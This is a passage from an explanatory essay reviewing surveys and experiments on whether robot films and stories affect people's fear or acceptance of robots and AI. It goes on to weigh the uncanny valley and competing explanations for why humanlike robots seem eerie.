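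Researchers disagree about which films are frightening. Riek and colleagues put *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, among the unfavourable portrayals. Brewer and colleagues list the same film's robots as examples of helpful or heroic AI.

Riek and colleagues think their result offers some support for contact theory, but they report the correlation only for the total number of films. Anyone who had seen nine of the twelve must have seen at least three from each half of the list, so the total can't show whether watching films about hostile robots made anyone more comfortable.

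### Remembering robots

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) offers more direct evidence about hostile robots. It surveyed 379 people with an average age of 66, a group that engineers hope to help with robots that fetch water or remind them to take pills. Participants listed up to three robot films they remembered watching, then described their feelings about the robots in them. The more robots they recalled, the less anxious they were about robots in general.

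This seemed to hold even when people recalled robots that were not friendly helpers, according to *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, an article from Penn State, the researchers' university. Waddell called it one of the most surprising results. *The Terminator* was among the films that participants named most often. Participants also had better attitudes toward robots if the ones they recalled looked more human or aroused more sympathy. The finding about looks is weak evidence about real androids, though, because a humanlike robot in a film is usually played by a human actor.

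Every participant named at least one film: 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. The study therefore compares people who remembered one robot film with people who remembered two or three, and has no group who remembered none. The number of films people named also depends on how well they remember what they watched. Someone who finds robots interesting will probably name more films than someone who has seen just as many robot films and forgotten them.

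The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. They assumed that recalling film robots affects anxiety, which then affects how useful and easy to operate people expect a robot to be, and then whether they would want one. A good fit between the model and the answers would not prove that this order is right, because the data could look much the same if people who already liked robots found film robots more memorable.

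Banks repeated part of the study with 410 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age and other characteristics. Participants could name up to nine robot characters, three each from print, the screen and interactive media such as games. They then watched a video of RoboThespian, a real humanoid robot with a rigid face, and rated how much they trusted it, what kind of mind they thought it had and whether they would work with it. The number of characters they recalled was not significantly related to these judgements.

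That looks like a failure to replicate the earlier result, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Banks's reported degrees of freedom imply that this test included only about 49 people, probably because most participants left at least one type of media blank and were dropped from the calculation. With 49 people, even a simple correlation as strong as the one Riek and colleagues found would only just reach significance, and the test would fail to detect it about half the time. Banks also measured trust and willingness to cooperate, whereas Sundar and colleagues measured anxiety.

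Banks suggests other reasons for the difference, including the younger sample and the wider range of media. Another suggested reason is that voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners have given people other machines to think about. The two studies agree about sympathy. Banks's participants were more willing to trust and work with the real robot if they remembered film robots as good and felt sorry for them. This link was weak too, with about 7% shared variation.

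*Media effects on the perceptions of robots* (Savela, Turja and colleagues, 2021) used much larger samples of 3,800 Finnish care workers and two groups of about 1,000 American adults. People who had encountered robots more in the media had better general attitudes towards them. The researchers also ran a trust game with 331 people. In such games, a player usually decides how much money to give a partner, who may not return any. Only exposure through factual media had a positive effect on trust in robots. The overall measure of exposure covered both factual media and fiction, so films may have contributed little to the better attitudes. The trust result suggests that someone could enjoy film robots and like the idea of real ones without being more willing to rely on them.

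### The survey that found more fear

Pintér describes a survey by Liang and Lee (2017) that suggests the opposite. They analysed answers that 1,541 American adults gave in May 2015. The survey company had drawn its panel at random from lists covering most of the population (probability sampling). Because participants were not recruited at a themed film screening or through a notice on Facebook, the results are a much better guide to the country as a whole.

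Liang and Lee measured fear with the four FARAI questions. The average was 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 4, just under "slightly afraid". They then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. About 44% were not afraid and 30% were slightly afraid. Another 16.5% were afraid and 9.5% very afraid, and together these make up the 26% whom Pintér describes as having moderate or high fear. (In a later round of the same survey series, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, but that is one question about jobs and isn't comparable with the 26%.)

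People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots, but the correlation was only 0.06. After Liang and Lee allowed for sex, age, education, income and employment, viewing explained an additional 0.4% of the variation in fear. A link that weak can be statistically significant because the sample is large, but it would be almost useless for guessing how afraid a particular person is.

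Other fears were far better predictors of fear of robots and AI. The correlation was 0.36 for fear of drones, 0.25 for fear of loneliness, and 0.23 for fear of unemployment. Liang and Lee suggest that people fear robots might displace them at work and in their relationships. Some people may also be more fearful in general and give higher ratings to everything on the list.

The measure of viewing was crude because it combined robot films with other genres. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how often they watched films and television about science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so someone who watched a vampire series every night would get the same score as someone who watched *The Terminator* every night. If robot films do frighten people, combining them with other genres would make the effect look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the small correlation that remains could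 come from viewers who like horror and have little to do with robots.

### Viewing combined with news and conversation

Most of these surveys questioned people only once. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in September and October. This let them test whether people who watched more science fiction in the spring had changed their views by the autumn, which gives better evidence of influence than a single survey.

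The researchers asked whether people supported developing AI, wanted public funding for it, or would ban it. Attitudes to AI aren't the same as fear of humanoid robots, but people closely associate AI with robots. Asked for the first thing they thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", 554 respondents, more than a quarter, mentioned robots.

Science fiction viewing made almost no difference on its own. On a support scale from 0 to 4, each step up in viewing frequency was associated with 0.04 points more support in the spring and predicted a positive change of 0.02 points by the autumn, but neither result was statistically significant.

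The open-ended answers also suggest that films don't dominate public thinking. About 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than one in fifty, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, but no more likely than anyone else to say that AI might get out of control. People who mentioned a fictional AI supported the technology about as much as people who didn't.

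Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model predicted support of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed such news, the scores were nearly the same, at 2.40 and 2.33. Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Predicted support was 2.65 for regular viewers who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. Among people who didn't watch science fiction, talking made little difference (2.59 without it and 2.48 with it).

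Brewer and colleagues had expected the result for news. They examined 114 American news stories about AI from the period and found that 55% included the theme of social progress, while 33% presented AI as an uncontrollable danger. Viewers who read such stories may come to see the friendly film robots as realistic and the murderous ones as far-fetched. The researchers had made no prediction about science fiction and conversation. After seeing the data, they suggested that menacing robots may give people more to talk about than helpful ones, so conversations keep returning to the danger. That is plausible, but they did not record what anyone talked about.

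The gaps between the scores also make these combinations look more important than they are, because the scores are predictions for people at the extremes, such as fans who talk about technology nearly every day. Across the whole sample, all three combinations the researchers tested (viewing with news, viewing with talk, and news with talk) added less than one percentage point to the variation the model explained.

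Bingaman and Tellesen (2025) found in *The Future of Farming* that heavy science fiction viewing was one of several media habits linked to how much Californians supported AI in agriculture. Respect for scientific authority strongly predicted positive attitudes, as it had in the national survey.

### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Measure of exposure | Measure of attitude | Result for people with more exposure |
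|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | Checklist of 12 robot films | Negative attitudes to robots | Better attitudes (correlation −0.28) |
| Sundar and colleagues | Up to three robot films recalled | Anxiety about robots | Less anxiety |
| Banks | Up to nine robot characters recalled | Trust in one real robot and views of its mind | No clear difference |
| Savela and colleagues | Exposure to robots in the media generally | General attitude and trust | Better attitudes, but more trust only from factual media |
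| Liang and Lee | How often people watched science fiction, fantasy and similar genres | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | Slightly more fear (correlation 0.06) |
| Brewer and colleagues | How often people watched science fiction | Support for AI | No clear difference from viewing alone |

The gap between the correlations in Riek and colleagues and in Liang and Lee probably comes from differences between the surveys rather than chance. If both groups were random samples, the usual margins of error would put the true correlation between about −0.38 and −0.17 for Riek and colleagues and between 0.01 and 0.11 for Liang and Lee, and these ranges don't overlap.

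The most obvious difference between the studies is in their questions. Sundar and colleagues asked whether older people would accept a robot as a helper, while Liang and Lee asked about machines that make their own decisions and take people's jobs. A person can happily let a robot bring him a glass of water and still worry about what autonomous machines will do to the country. Films might even encourage both attitudes, by making robots familiar as companions and alarming as a force in society.

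Viewing may go with worry mainly when a survey question resembles a film plot. That would explain why people who knew more film villains in Horstmann and Krämer's survey expected more threat from robots but were not clearly more anxious about them. By Pintér's account, Young and Carpenter found that heavy science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, the real machines whose purpose is closest to the Terminator's. Separate scores for the NARS statements on dealing with robots and on robots' influence on society could have helped to test this idea, but Riek and colleagues report only the total.

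The same person could also easily count as a heavy viewer on one measure of exposure and a light viewer on another. People score high on a checklist if they have seen many robot films, even if they saw each one only once, twenty years ago. They score high on a memory task if the films made an impression on them, and on a question about frequency if they watch a lot of television now, whatever is in it.

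The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Secret Cinema's audience had paid to dress up and wander around a film set, and probably enjoyed films more than most people do. However, they didn't know they would see *Blade Runner*, so they hadn't come because of the robots. Age may matter as well. Sundar and colleagues studied only people over 60, some of whom named robots from their youth, such as Robby in *Forbidden Planet* (1956). Pintér describes an Italian survey by Sartori and Bocca in which people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people, which the researchers attributed partly to darker series and films such as *Black Mirror* and *Ex Machina*. In Liang and Lee's American data, however, older people were very slightly more afraid.

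Enthusiasm for technology is probably the most serious problem for the surveys with reassuring results. People who like technology may both watch more robot films and fear robots less, which could have produced the correlation that Riek and colleagues found even if the films had no effect. After Brewer and colleagues controlled for people's reliance on technology, interest in technology news and respect for science, the remaining link was close to zero.

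The same problem could make Liang and Lee's result too small. They controlled for education and income but not for interest in technology. If enthusiasts watch a lot of science fiction and are less afraid of robots than other people, their answers would lower the correlation and hide some of the fear that films cause in everyone else. We can't tell from the published figures how much difference this makes.

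None of these surveys could detect an influence that reached everybody, because they compare people who watch a lot of robot films with people in the same society who watch fewer. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* has probably still seen its metal skull with red eyes on a poster or beside a news story, and knows roughly what it stands for. If such images had made the whole population warier, heavy and light viewers would give similar answers and the correlation would be close to zero. To find that effect, researchers would need to compare this population with people who had never come across these stories, and a country like the United States probably has few of them.

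## What happens when researchers give people a robot story?

Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the viewing surveys, because people who already like robots can't choose to be in the group that sees more of them. But an experiment only measures the effect of one more story on people who have seen robot stories all their lives.

### A visitor from Telvikos

*Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (Mara, Appel and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Linz, Austria. The experiment used Telenoid, a robot that Osaka University and Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory developed in 2009 for talking to people at a distance. It relays an operator's voice and facial movements. The researchers call it an android, although it is the size of a puppet and looks only vaguely human.

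Seventy-five visitors aged 17 to 68 took part, none of whom had encountered the robot before. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. One group read a science fiction story about Telenoid, another read a factual leaflet, and the third read nothing. Both texts were one page long and described the robot's appearance, functions and uses, such as helping old people keep in touch with their families. EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust* reprints part of the story, in which Telenoid belongs to a species of robots from a place called Telvikos. When two people on Earth are far apart and want to talk, one of these robots travels to them by "Chronoportation".

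Each visitor then sat on a sofa with Telenoid on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. A museum employee operated the robot and asked everyone the same prepared questions, such as how they had travelled to the museum. The employee didn't know what each visitor had read, so couldn't be friendlier to those who had read the story. Afterwards the visitors rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

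| Average rating | Story | Leaflet | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the robot | 5.24 | 4.50 | 3.92 |
| Willingness to get one and use it | 3.95 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The choice of text accounted for about 19% of the variation in usefulness ratings and 11% in willingness, which is a lot for a single page. The averages are imprecise because the analysis covered 72 people, about 24 in each group. Willingness averaged 1.21 points higher in the story group than in the leaflet group, but a rough calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.1.

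Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, report that people who had read the story also found Telenoid significantly less eerie than either other group did. According to the earlier paper, eeriness followed a pattern similar to the ratings in the table.

EEJournal reported that the story made visitors a third more likely to want to take the robot home. The figure seems to come from the average ratings, since 3.95 is about a third higher than 2.94, but those ratings measure enthusiasm and don't show how many people wanted a Telenoid. Even the story group's average was just under the midpoint of the scale, so the story moved the average response from mild reluctance to near indifference.

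The leaflet didn't increase willingness, so the benefit probably didn't come from the information that both texts contained. The story's plot, time travel or alien robots may have helped, or the story may have put people in a good mood before they picked up a strange object. The researchers tested only one story and one robot, so they couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

### Does seeming more human make a robot less eerie?

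Mara and Appel's explanation starts from the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the robot looks almost perfectly human. In the Linz experiment, people who had read the story saw Telenoid as more humanlike, which statistically accounted for their lower eeriness ratings.

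This can fit the theory that eeriness comes from resemblance to people, if Telenoid starts near the bottom of the valley. A story that gives it a job and a home could then make it seem more human and less eerie. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) offers a simpler interpretation, that the story gave people a context for the robot and prepared them to meet it.

The evidence that the story reduced eeriness by making the robot seem more humanlike is weaker than the evidence that it reduced eeriness at all. The researchers controlled who read the story, but not how humanlike each visitor found the robot. Visitors rated eeriness and human-likeness after the same five minutes, so someone who had enjoyed the conversation might well have called the robot less eerie and more human for that reason alone.

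Other experiments had mixed results on whether making a robot seem more human helps. Yam and colleagues (2021) did the opposite of the Linz story by encouraging people to think of humanoid robots as having no feelings. This made the robots less unnerving, both to participants who viewed one in a study and to guests who dealt with real ones at a hotel in Japan. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) showed some participants videos arguing that robots could have conscious minds. Those participants expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion. They saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans special, but not to safety or jobs. They also chose a pro-robot organisation for a donation somewhat more often (50% to 40%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

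The three studies show that what people hear about a robot beforehand can change how eerie it seems, but they don't yet give a rule for predicting the direction. The last two results may differ because the 2025 experiment was about robots that look perfectly human, whereas the hotel guests met existing machines. A mind might seem fitting in a body that could pass for a person's and disturbing in one that is obviously artificial. That explanation doesn't fit the Telenoid result, because Telenoid is obviously artificial too, and the visitors who found it more human were less disturbed by it.

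### Ninety minutes with a friendly robot

Reading a one-page story about a robot you are about to hold is very different from watching a film at the cinema. Appel and colleagues came closer to the cinema experience by showing students a complete film. They recruited 65 students, then excluded three who didn't finish the study and six who had seen or heard of one of the films. The remaining 56 students had an average age of 21, and 41 of them were women.

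The researchers randomly assigned 29 of the students to watch *Robot & Frank* and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists are sent to interview a man who says he has invented a time machine. The second film was a well-chosen comparison because the main relevant difference is that it has no robot. Both films came out in the summer of 2012, last just under an hour and a half, are set in the near future and had the same rating on IMDb. The students also found them about equally absorbing, at 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale.

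After the film, the students answered three sets of questions on five-point scales about humanoid robots that help elderly people. The first set was about how clear an idea they had of such robots, the second about how well the robots fitted with their own principles and view of themselves, and the third about whether they would use one for themselves or their relatives. About 16 days later they answered all three sets again online.

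*Robot & Frank* raised the clarity score by 1.00 points, with a standard error of 0.23, and the gain was still 0.97 at the second survey. This large, lasting gain is fairly unsurprising, because one item asked whether students could name several chores a robot might do for an old person, and half of them had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot looks after an old man.

Willingness to use a robot hardly differed between the groups. Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* scored 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.25. An approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

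0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.25 = −0.33 to 0.65

The film may have put students off a little, made no difference, or improved their attitudes by nearly two thirds of a point. A study of this size has a good (80%) chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 0.7 points or larger. To have that same chance of detecting a difference of 0.16, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,000 students.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology. They base this on an indirect effect, one that passes through intermediate steps. In their model, the film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more on the questions about fit with oneself, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 points more willingness. The indirect effect is the product of these three numbers, 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.07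 to 0.70, which excludes zero.

Only the first of these three steps was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations between the same students' answers in the same booklet. A student who had always liked the idea of care robots would probably have a clear picture of them, feel that they fitted her principles and be willing to use one, whichever film she saw. In the last step, the questions on fit and willingness are also close to being the same. One item on fit was whether students were reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and one on willingness was whether they could imagine using such a robot in their own old age.

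The published figures also show that the film lowered willingness through some routes. In this kind of model, the effects along all the routes from the film to willingness add up to the overall difference of 0.16. The favourable route contributes 0.30, and the part of the film's effect that bypasses both intermediate steps contributes 0.03. The remaining routes must therefore add up to about −0.17, which cancels more than half of the gain. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology may also provoke aversion. If so, the film gave some students both a better understanding of care robots and a reason to avoid them, and the favourable route alone doesn't show whether the film did more good than harm.

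The Linz story did much better at making people want a robot. One likely reason is that its readers had just held and talked to the robot they were judging, while the students were judging robots they had never encountered, for a stage of life that most of them wouldn't reach for another fifty years.

Both experiments used a helpful robot, so they provide little evidence about the effects of *The Terminator*. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

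### Reminding people of killer robots

Young and Carpenter surveyed people about dangerous robots but didn't show them a film. They added questions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, to a 2013 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. Carpenter's openDemocracy article *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% opposed such weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether science fiction was responsible for this opposition, as supporters of the weapons often claim.

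The researchers varied the order of the film questions and whether people read about "killer robots" or autonomous weapons. The other comparisons depended on what people had chosen to watch.

| Comparison | Who decided which group people were in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or a neutral name | Researchers, at random | No significant difference |
| Film questions before or after the weapons questions | Researchers, at random | No significant difference overall |
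| Many or few science fiction films seen | The viewers | Heavy viewers more opposed |
| Frightening series such as *Terminator*, or hopeful ones such as *Star Trek* | The viewers | Viewers of the frightening ones more opposed |

The label made no difference, although many people assume it does. Calling the campaign for a ban the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made no difference either, and Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

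The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't rule out a small one. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the survey would more often than not have missed a shift of five percentage points caused by the film questions. Those questions were also a mild reminder of killer robots, since only some of the popular titles they listed featured them, and ticking off *The Terminator* on a list doesn't recreate the feeling of watching it.

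Heavy viewing is only correlated with greater opposition, and heavy viewers may also differ from others in age, politics or interest in war. The gap between *Terminator* and *Star Trek* viewers is more interesting because it concerns the content of the stories. Pintér treats it as partial support for the idea that frightening messages matter, but people who already distrust military technology may prefer darker films.

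Heavy viewers who answered the film questions first showed extra opposition, a finding that combines the two kinds of evidence. The researchers chose the question order at random, so the reminder probably did cause the extra opposition. But the result doesn't show that years of viewing made people sensitive to the reminder, because the researchers didn't assign how much they watched. In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe a strong effect among science fiction fans, but the word "effect" fits the reminder better than the viewing.

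### A picture of the Terminator

Bingaman and colleagues' survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 is the only one of these experiments to use the Terminator's image. Everyone read a short definition of artificial intelligence, to which the researchers added a hopeful sentence about AI, a warning, both or neither. People also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: a smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri; two real personal robots; or a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron. These combinations made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

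Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the warning. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither.

Bingaman and colleagues had predicted that the film villains would lower support and that the pictures of real technology would raise it, but neither happened reliably. The two real robots had roughly human features, so if a humanoid shape were enough to put people off AI, these pictures might have reduced support. People may not have known how to interpret the pictures, or may not have connected a small household robot with a question about public funding for AI.

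Of the 16 combinations of text and pictures, average support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with Skynet and the film robots. The gap is 0.48 points, but with 16 groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3. A statistical test of the combinations as a whole suggests that chance isn't the full explanation, though the combinations account for only about 1% of the variation in support.

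Both this survey and Young and Carpenter's tested reminders of films that most people already knew, and neither reminder had much influence on the sample as a whole. A single picture of a metal skull beside a news story therefore probably doesn't change many minds. We can't tell from these results how the film affected people who saw it for the first time.

### The film that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to watch either a frightening feature film about a humanoid robot or something else, and then compared the two groups' attitudes. Kumar and Rukmini's study of engineering students had no comparison group that didn't watch the films.

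Recent experiments have mostly moved towards friendly portrayals and footage of real machines. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), from the University of Portsmouth, found that portrayals combining stories and images improved people's attitudes to such robots. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster and colleagues showed 160 people four popular videos from Boston Dynamics, which makes agile walking robots, and one of a robot vacuum cleaner. Watching the advanced robots affected participants' attitudes to future AI. Abilities that were unexpectedly humanlike seemed to do more than humanlike looks to make people think a robot had a mind.

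Even real footage can mislead people about what a robot can do. For *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), researchers assembled 20 videos, some showing robots under remote control and others made with computer-generated images. Each participant watched 12, and only some participants saw disclosures with them. This is a sensible way to study what the public expects of robots, but the videos don't have a plot or a villain.

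*The Terminator* would be hard to test. Appel and colleagues could exclude everyone who had heard of their films because only six people had. The same rule would have left hardly anyone for a study of *The Terminator*, and those few would have been unusual. Researchers would probably have to use an obscure film or make one.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, because people who have just watched a frightening robot film may be nervous about everything, including robots. A second group would watch an equally frightening film with a human killer. If both groups became equally nervous about robots, the cause would be the fright rather than the robot character. A third group could watch a film with a friendly robot, to test whether the character's behaviour matters more than its presence.

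Such a study would need about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of the Linz story but large enough to matter. The Linz researchers measured the result better than most later researchers, because they put a real robot in people's laps and asked about that robot rather than robots in general.

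## Does the unease come from stories or from the robot's look?

A person can find a robot creepy without knowing what it does or who made it. If appearance alone can cause that reaction, people might feel much the same about robots in a world without science fiction. The best-known explanation based on appearance is the uncanny valley, which Mori described in a 1970 essay in the Japanese magazine *Energy*. An authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, appeared in 2012.

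### Mori's curve

Mori imagined a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis and *shinwakan*, a Japanese term translated as affinity or familiarity, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm sits near zero on both axes because it has no face or legs and people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot has a face, two arms and two legs, and children become attached to it, so it sits partway up a hill on the graph.

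The curve then drops, and Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with veins, fingernails and even fingerprints. Someone takes it for a real hand, shakes it, and feels a cold, limp, boneless grip. Affinity falls below zero, and the hand becomes eerie. The curve climbs again on the far side of the valley, past the bunraku puppet of traditional Japanese theatre, to a healthy human being at the top. Close up, the puppet looks less real than the hand, but Mori ranks it higher because a theatre audience sits some distance away, watches it move and becomes absorbed in the play. So even in the original essay, a story can change how people feel about an artificial body.

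Mori expected movement to make the hill higher and the valley deeper. A factory robot is a greasy machine when it is switched off, but people warm to it a little if its gripper moves like a hand. A prosthetic hand that is already eerie gets worse when its fingers move. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile, and its designer found that the smile turned creepy at half speed.

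On Mori's graph, a healthy person who dies stops moving, turns cold and pale, and drops from the top of the curve deep into the valley. A moving corpse would be lower still. Mori suspected that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses and members of other species.

Mori did not base this idea on measurements. He told the journalist Norri Kageki in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012) that "the uncanny valley was my intuition". He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling. Robots that looked like people did not yet exist. He meant the idea as advice to designers, and he still tells them to stop at the first peak on his graph and make robots that are a little like people.

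In *No Place for Robots* (2020), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson points out that the axes of Mori's graphs have no fixed intervals, and objects to treating the reaction as universal. Age, religion, culture and much else could affect who feels it. Robertson also notes that Mori's original graph of moving figures put a physically disabled person in the uncanny valley, an example the English version left out. Its inclusion suggests that some of what Mori took for instinct may have been prejudice.

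### Why a face might disturb people

Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, sort the causes psychologists have proposed for the effect into nine classes. Four ideas are especially useful for robots.

One explanation for the unease is a mismatch between features. A robotic-looking head may speak with a human voice, or realistic skin may surround eyes that are too large. People are more sensitive to errors of proportion in realistic faces, which may be why the same large eyes look charming on a cartoon.

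Another explanation is that viewers can't decide whether the figure is a person or a thing, or whether it is alive, and the doubt itself is unpleasant.

A third account builds on Mori's remark about self-preservation. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016) connect the uncanny valley with avoiding infection. People are more likely to catch a disease from a human than from a distantly related animal, so signs of sickness should repel them more when the body looks more human. Corpses and dead-looking faces would repel people for the same reason.

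Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, attribute the unease to the mind that people perceive behind a robot's face. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. People accept machines that act, but they expect machines to feel nothing. Expressive eyes conflict with that expectation because they suggest that the robot can feel.

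These accounts make different predictions about three kinds of robot head.

| Proposed cause | Bare metal skull | Blank visor | Nearly perfect human face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched features | Little unease, since the parts match | Little, unless it has a very human voice | Strong if the eyes or mouth look less real than the skin |
| Doubt about person or thing | Little, since it is plainly a machine | Little | Strong |
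| Reminder of death or disease | Strong | Little | Strong if the face is pale or oddly still |
| Apparent feelings | Little | Little | Strong if the face seems to express emotion |

Under all four accounts, designers have reason to worry about a nearly perfect face but little reason to worry about a visor. The accounts differ on the skull. Diel and MacDorman argue against the category account by pointing out that a skeleton is uncanny even though everyone knows what it is. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, exclude death imagery and horror from the uncanny valley, reserving the term for discomfort that comes from being almost human. By that definition, fear of the Terminator's endoskeleton has little to do with the uncanny valley.

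The half-burned Terminator, with torn flesh over steel and one glowing eye, is a much better example of mismatch. The replicants of *Blade Runner* are hardly in the uncanny valley, because they look like healthy people. Of the four accounts, only Gray and Wegner's clearly explains why replicants would make people uneasy, and it applies only once someone learns that they are manufactured and have feelings.

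### Which explanation fits best?

Diel and MacDorman tested the theories against one another by asking 136 participants to rate pictures for eeriness and coldness. For some pictures, the researchers turned the eyes and mouth upside down in otherwise upright human and cat faces, and made equivalent changes to houses. Other pictures showed distorted faces, diseased body parts and "greebles", invented objects that belong to no familiar category.

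Two theories each predicted eight of the nine significant effects. One is that people react to a wrong arrangement of features. The other is a version of the theory that people dislike unusual examples of a category, in which the dislike grows as the example looks more human. The theory that people are avoiding threats such as disease predicted seven effects, the mismatch theory six, and the theory based on doubt about categories only three. The scores depend partly on the researchers' choice of comparisons, as they acknowledge, and the pictures were still. But the result counts against the popular idea that robots disturb people mainly because people can't tell what they are.

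Other work gives that idea more support. The experiment in *Understanding the Uncanny* measured aversion by counting how often people ended an encounter, and found that both unusual features and ambiguity between robot and person provoked it. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found inconsistent evidence for the valley in general but support for mismatch as one cause. There may be several causes, and more than one could apply to a single android.

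Gray and Wegner's experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether the unease comes from the robot's look or from stories. In the first, people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a humanlike face. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. On a scale from 1 (not at all uneasy) to 5 (extremely uneasy), unease averaged 1.77 among people who saw the face and 1.32 among those who saw the wiring. People who saw the face also thought the robot was slightly more capable of feeling pain and fear.

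In the second experiment, 45 people read a description of a supercomputer and saw no robot. Unease averaged 1.22 when the computer was only powerful and 1.36 when it could plan and control itself, but 3.27 when it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a third experiment with 44 people, a photograph of a man was more unsettling when the text described him as unable to feel (2.88) than when it described him as normal (1.88) or unable to plan (1.98).

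A few words about a computer's feelings therefore disturbed people far more than the sight of Kaspar's face. The participants were different and the samples small, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Still, the description was in effect a very short science fiction story, and it produced the kind of unease that researchers usually attribute to a robot's looks. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found something similar in online experiments that used written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan, and robots that were only tools seemed the least eerie.

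Apparent feelings can't fully explain the unease, because diseased body parts and distorted cats disturb people without raising any question of whether a machine has emotions. The Linz museum story, which made Telenoid seem both more human and less eerie, also fits the theory poorly. Perhaps the purpose of a robot's feelings matters. A lonely supercomputer that feels fear offers people no obvious benefit, whereas Telenoid was meant to bring separated people together. Nobody has directly tested whether this difference matters.

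The unease may also depend on how long people see a face. Neuroscience News' *Why Human-Like Robots Elicit Uncanny Feelings* describes an experiment in which people saw human, android and mechanical faces for varying fractions of a second and rated how alive they looked. Perceived aliveness fell as exposure time increased. The researchers propose that people first take an android for a person and then change their minds, much as the person in Mori's imagined handshake does.

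### Is there really a valley?

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 results from 72 studies. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations (95% interval 0.80 to 1.22), which is large enough to see in an ordinary questionnaire study without any statistics.

The average combines two comparisons. Almost-human figures scored 1.34 standard deviations below real humans, but only 0.64 below less humanlike figures. The first gap is partly due to people liking other people, since many questionnaires ask about warmth and friendliness. The second is more useful to robot designers, because their alternative to an almost-human robot is a more mechanical one.

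Much of the evidence also comes from pictures that don't resemble any robot on sale. Deliberately distorted faces gave the largest effect, 1.46. Researchers often make other test images by blending a robot's face with a human one in steps (morphing), which can leave ghostly traces that are themselves eerie. Only three studies compared existing robots or characters in standardised images. Their average effect was 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.77, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. Encounters with physical robots gave no significant effect, although only one paper had tested them.

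Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, included only real robots in their meta-analysis, which people met in person or saw in photographs and videos. The 49 studies had 3,556 participants and all used the same questionnaire to measure human likeness and likability. People liked robots more as the robots became more humanlike, until the curve levelled off about three quarters of the way along the human-likeness scale, with no drop.

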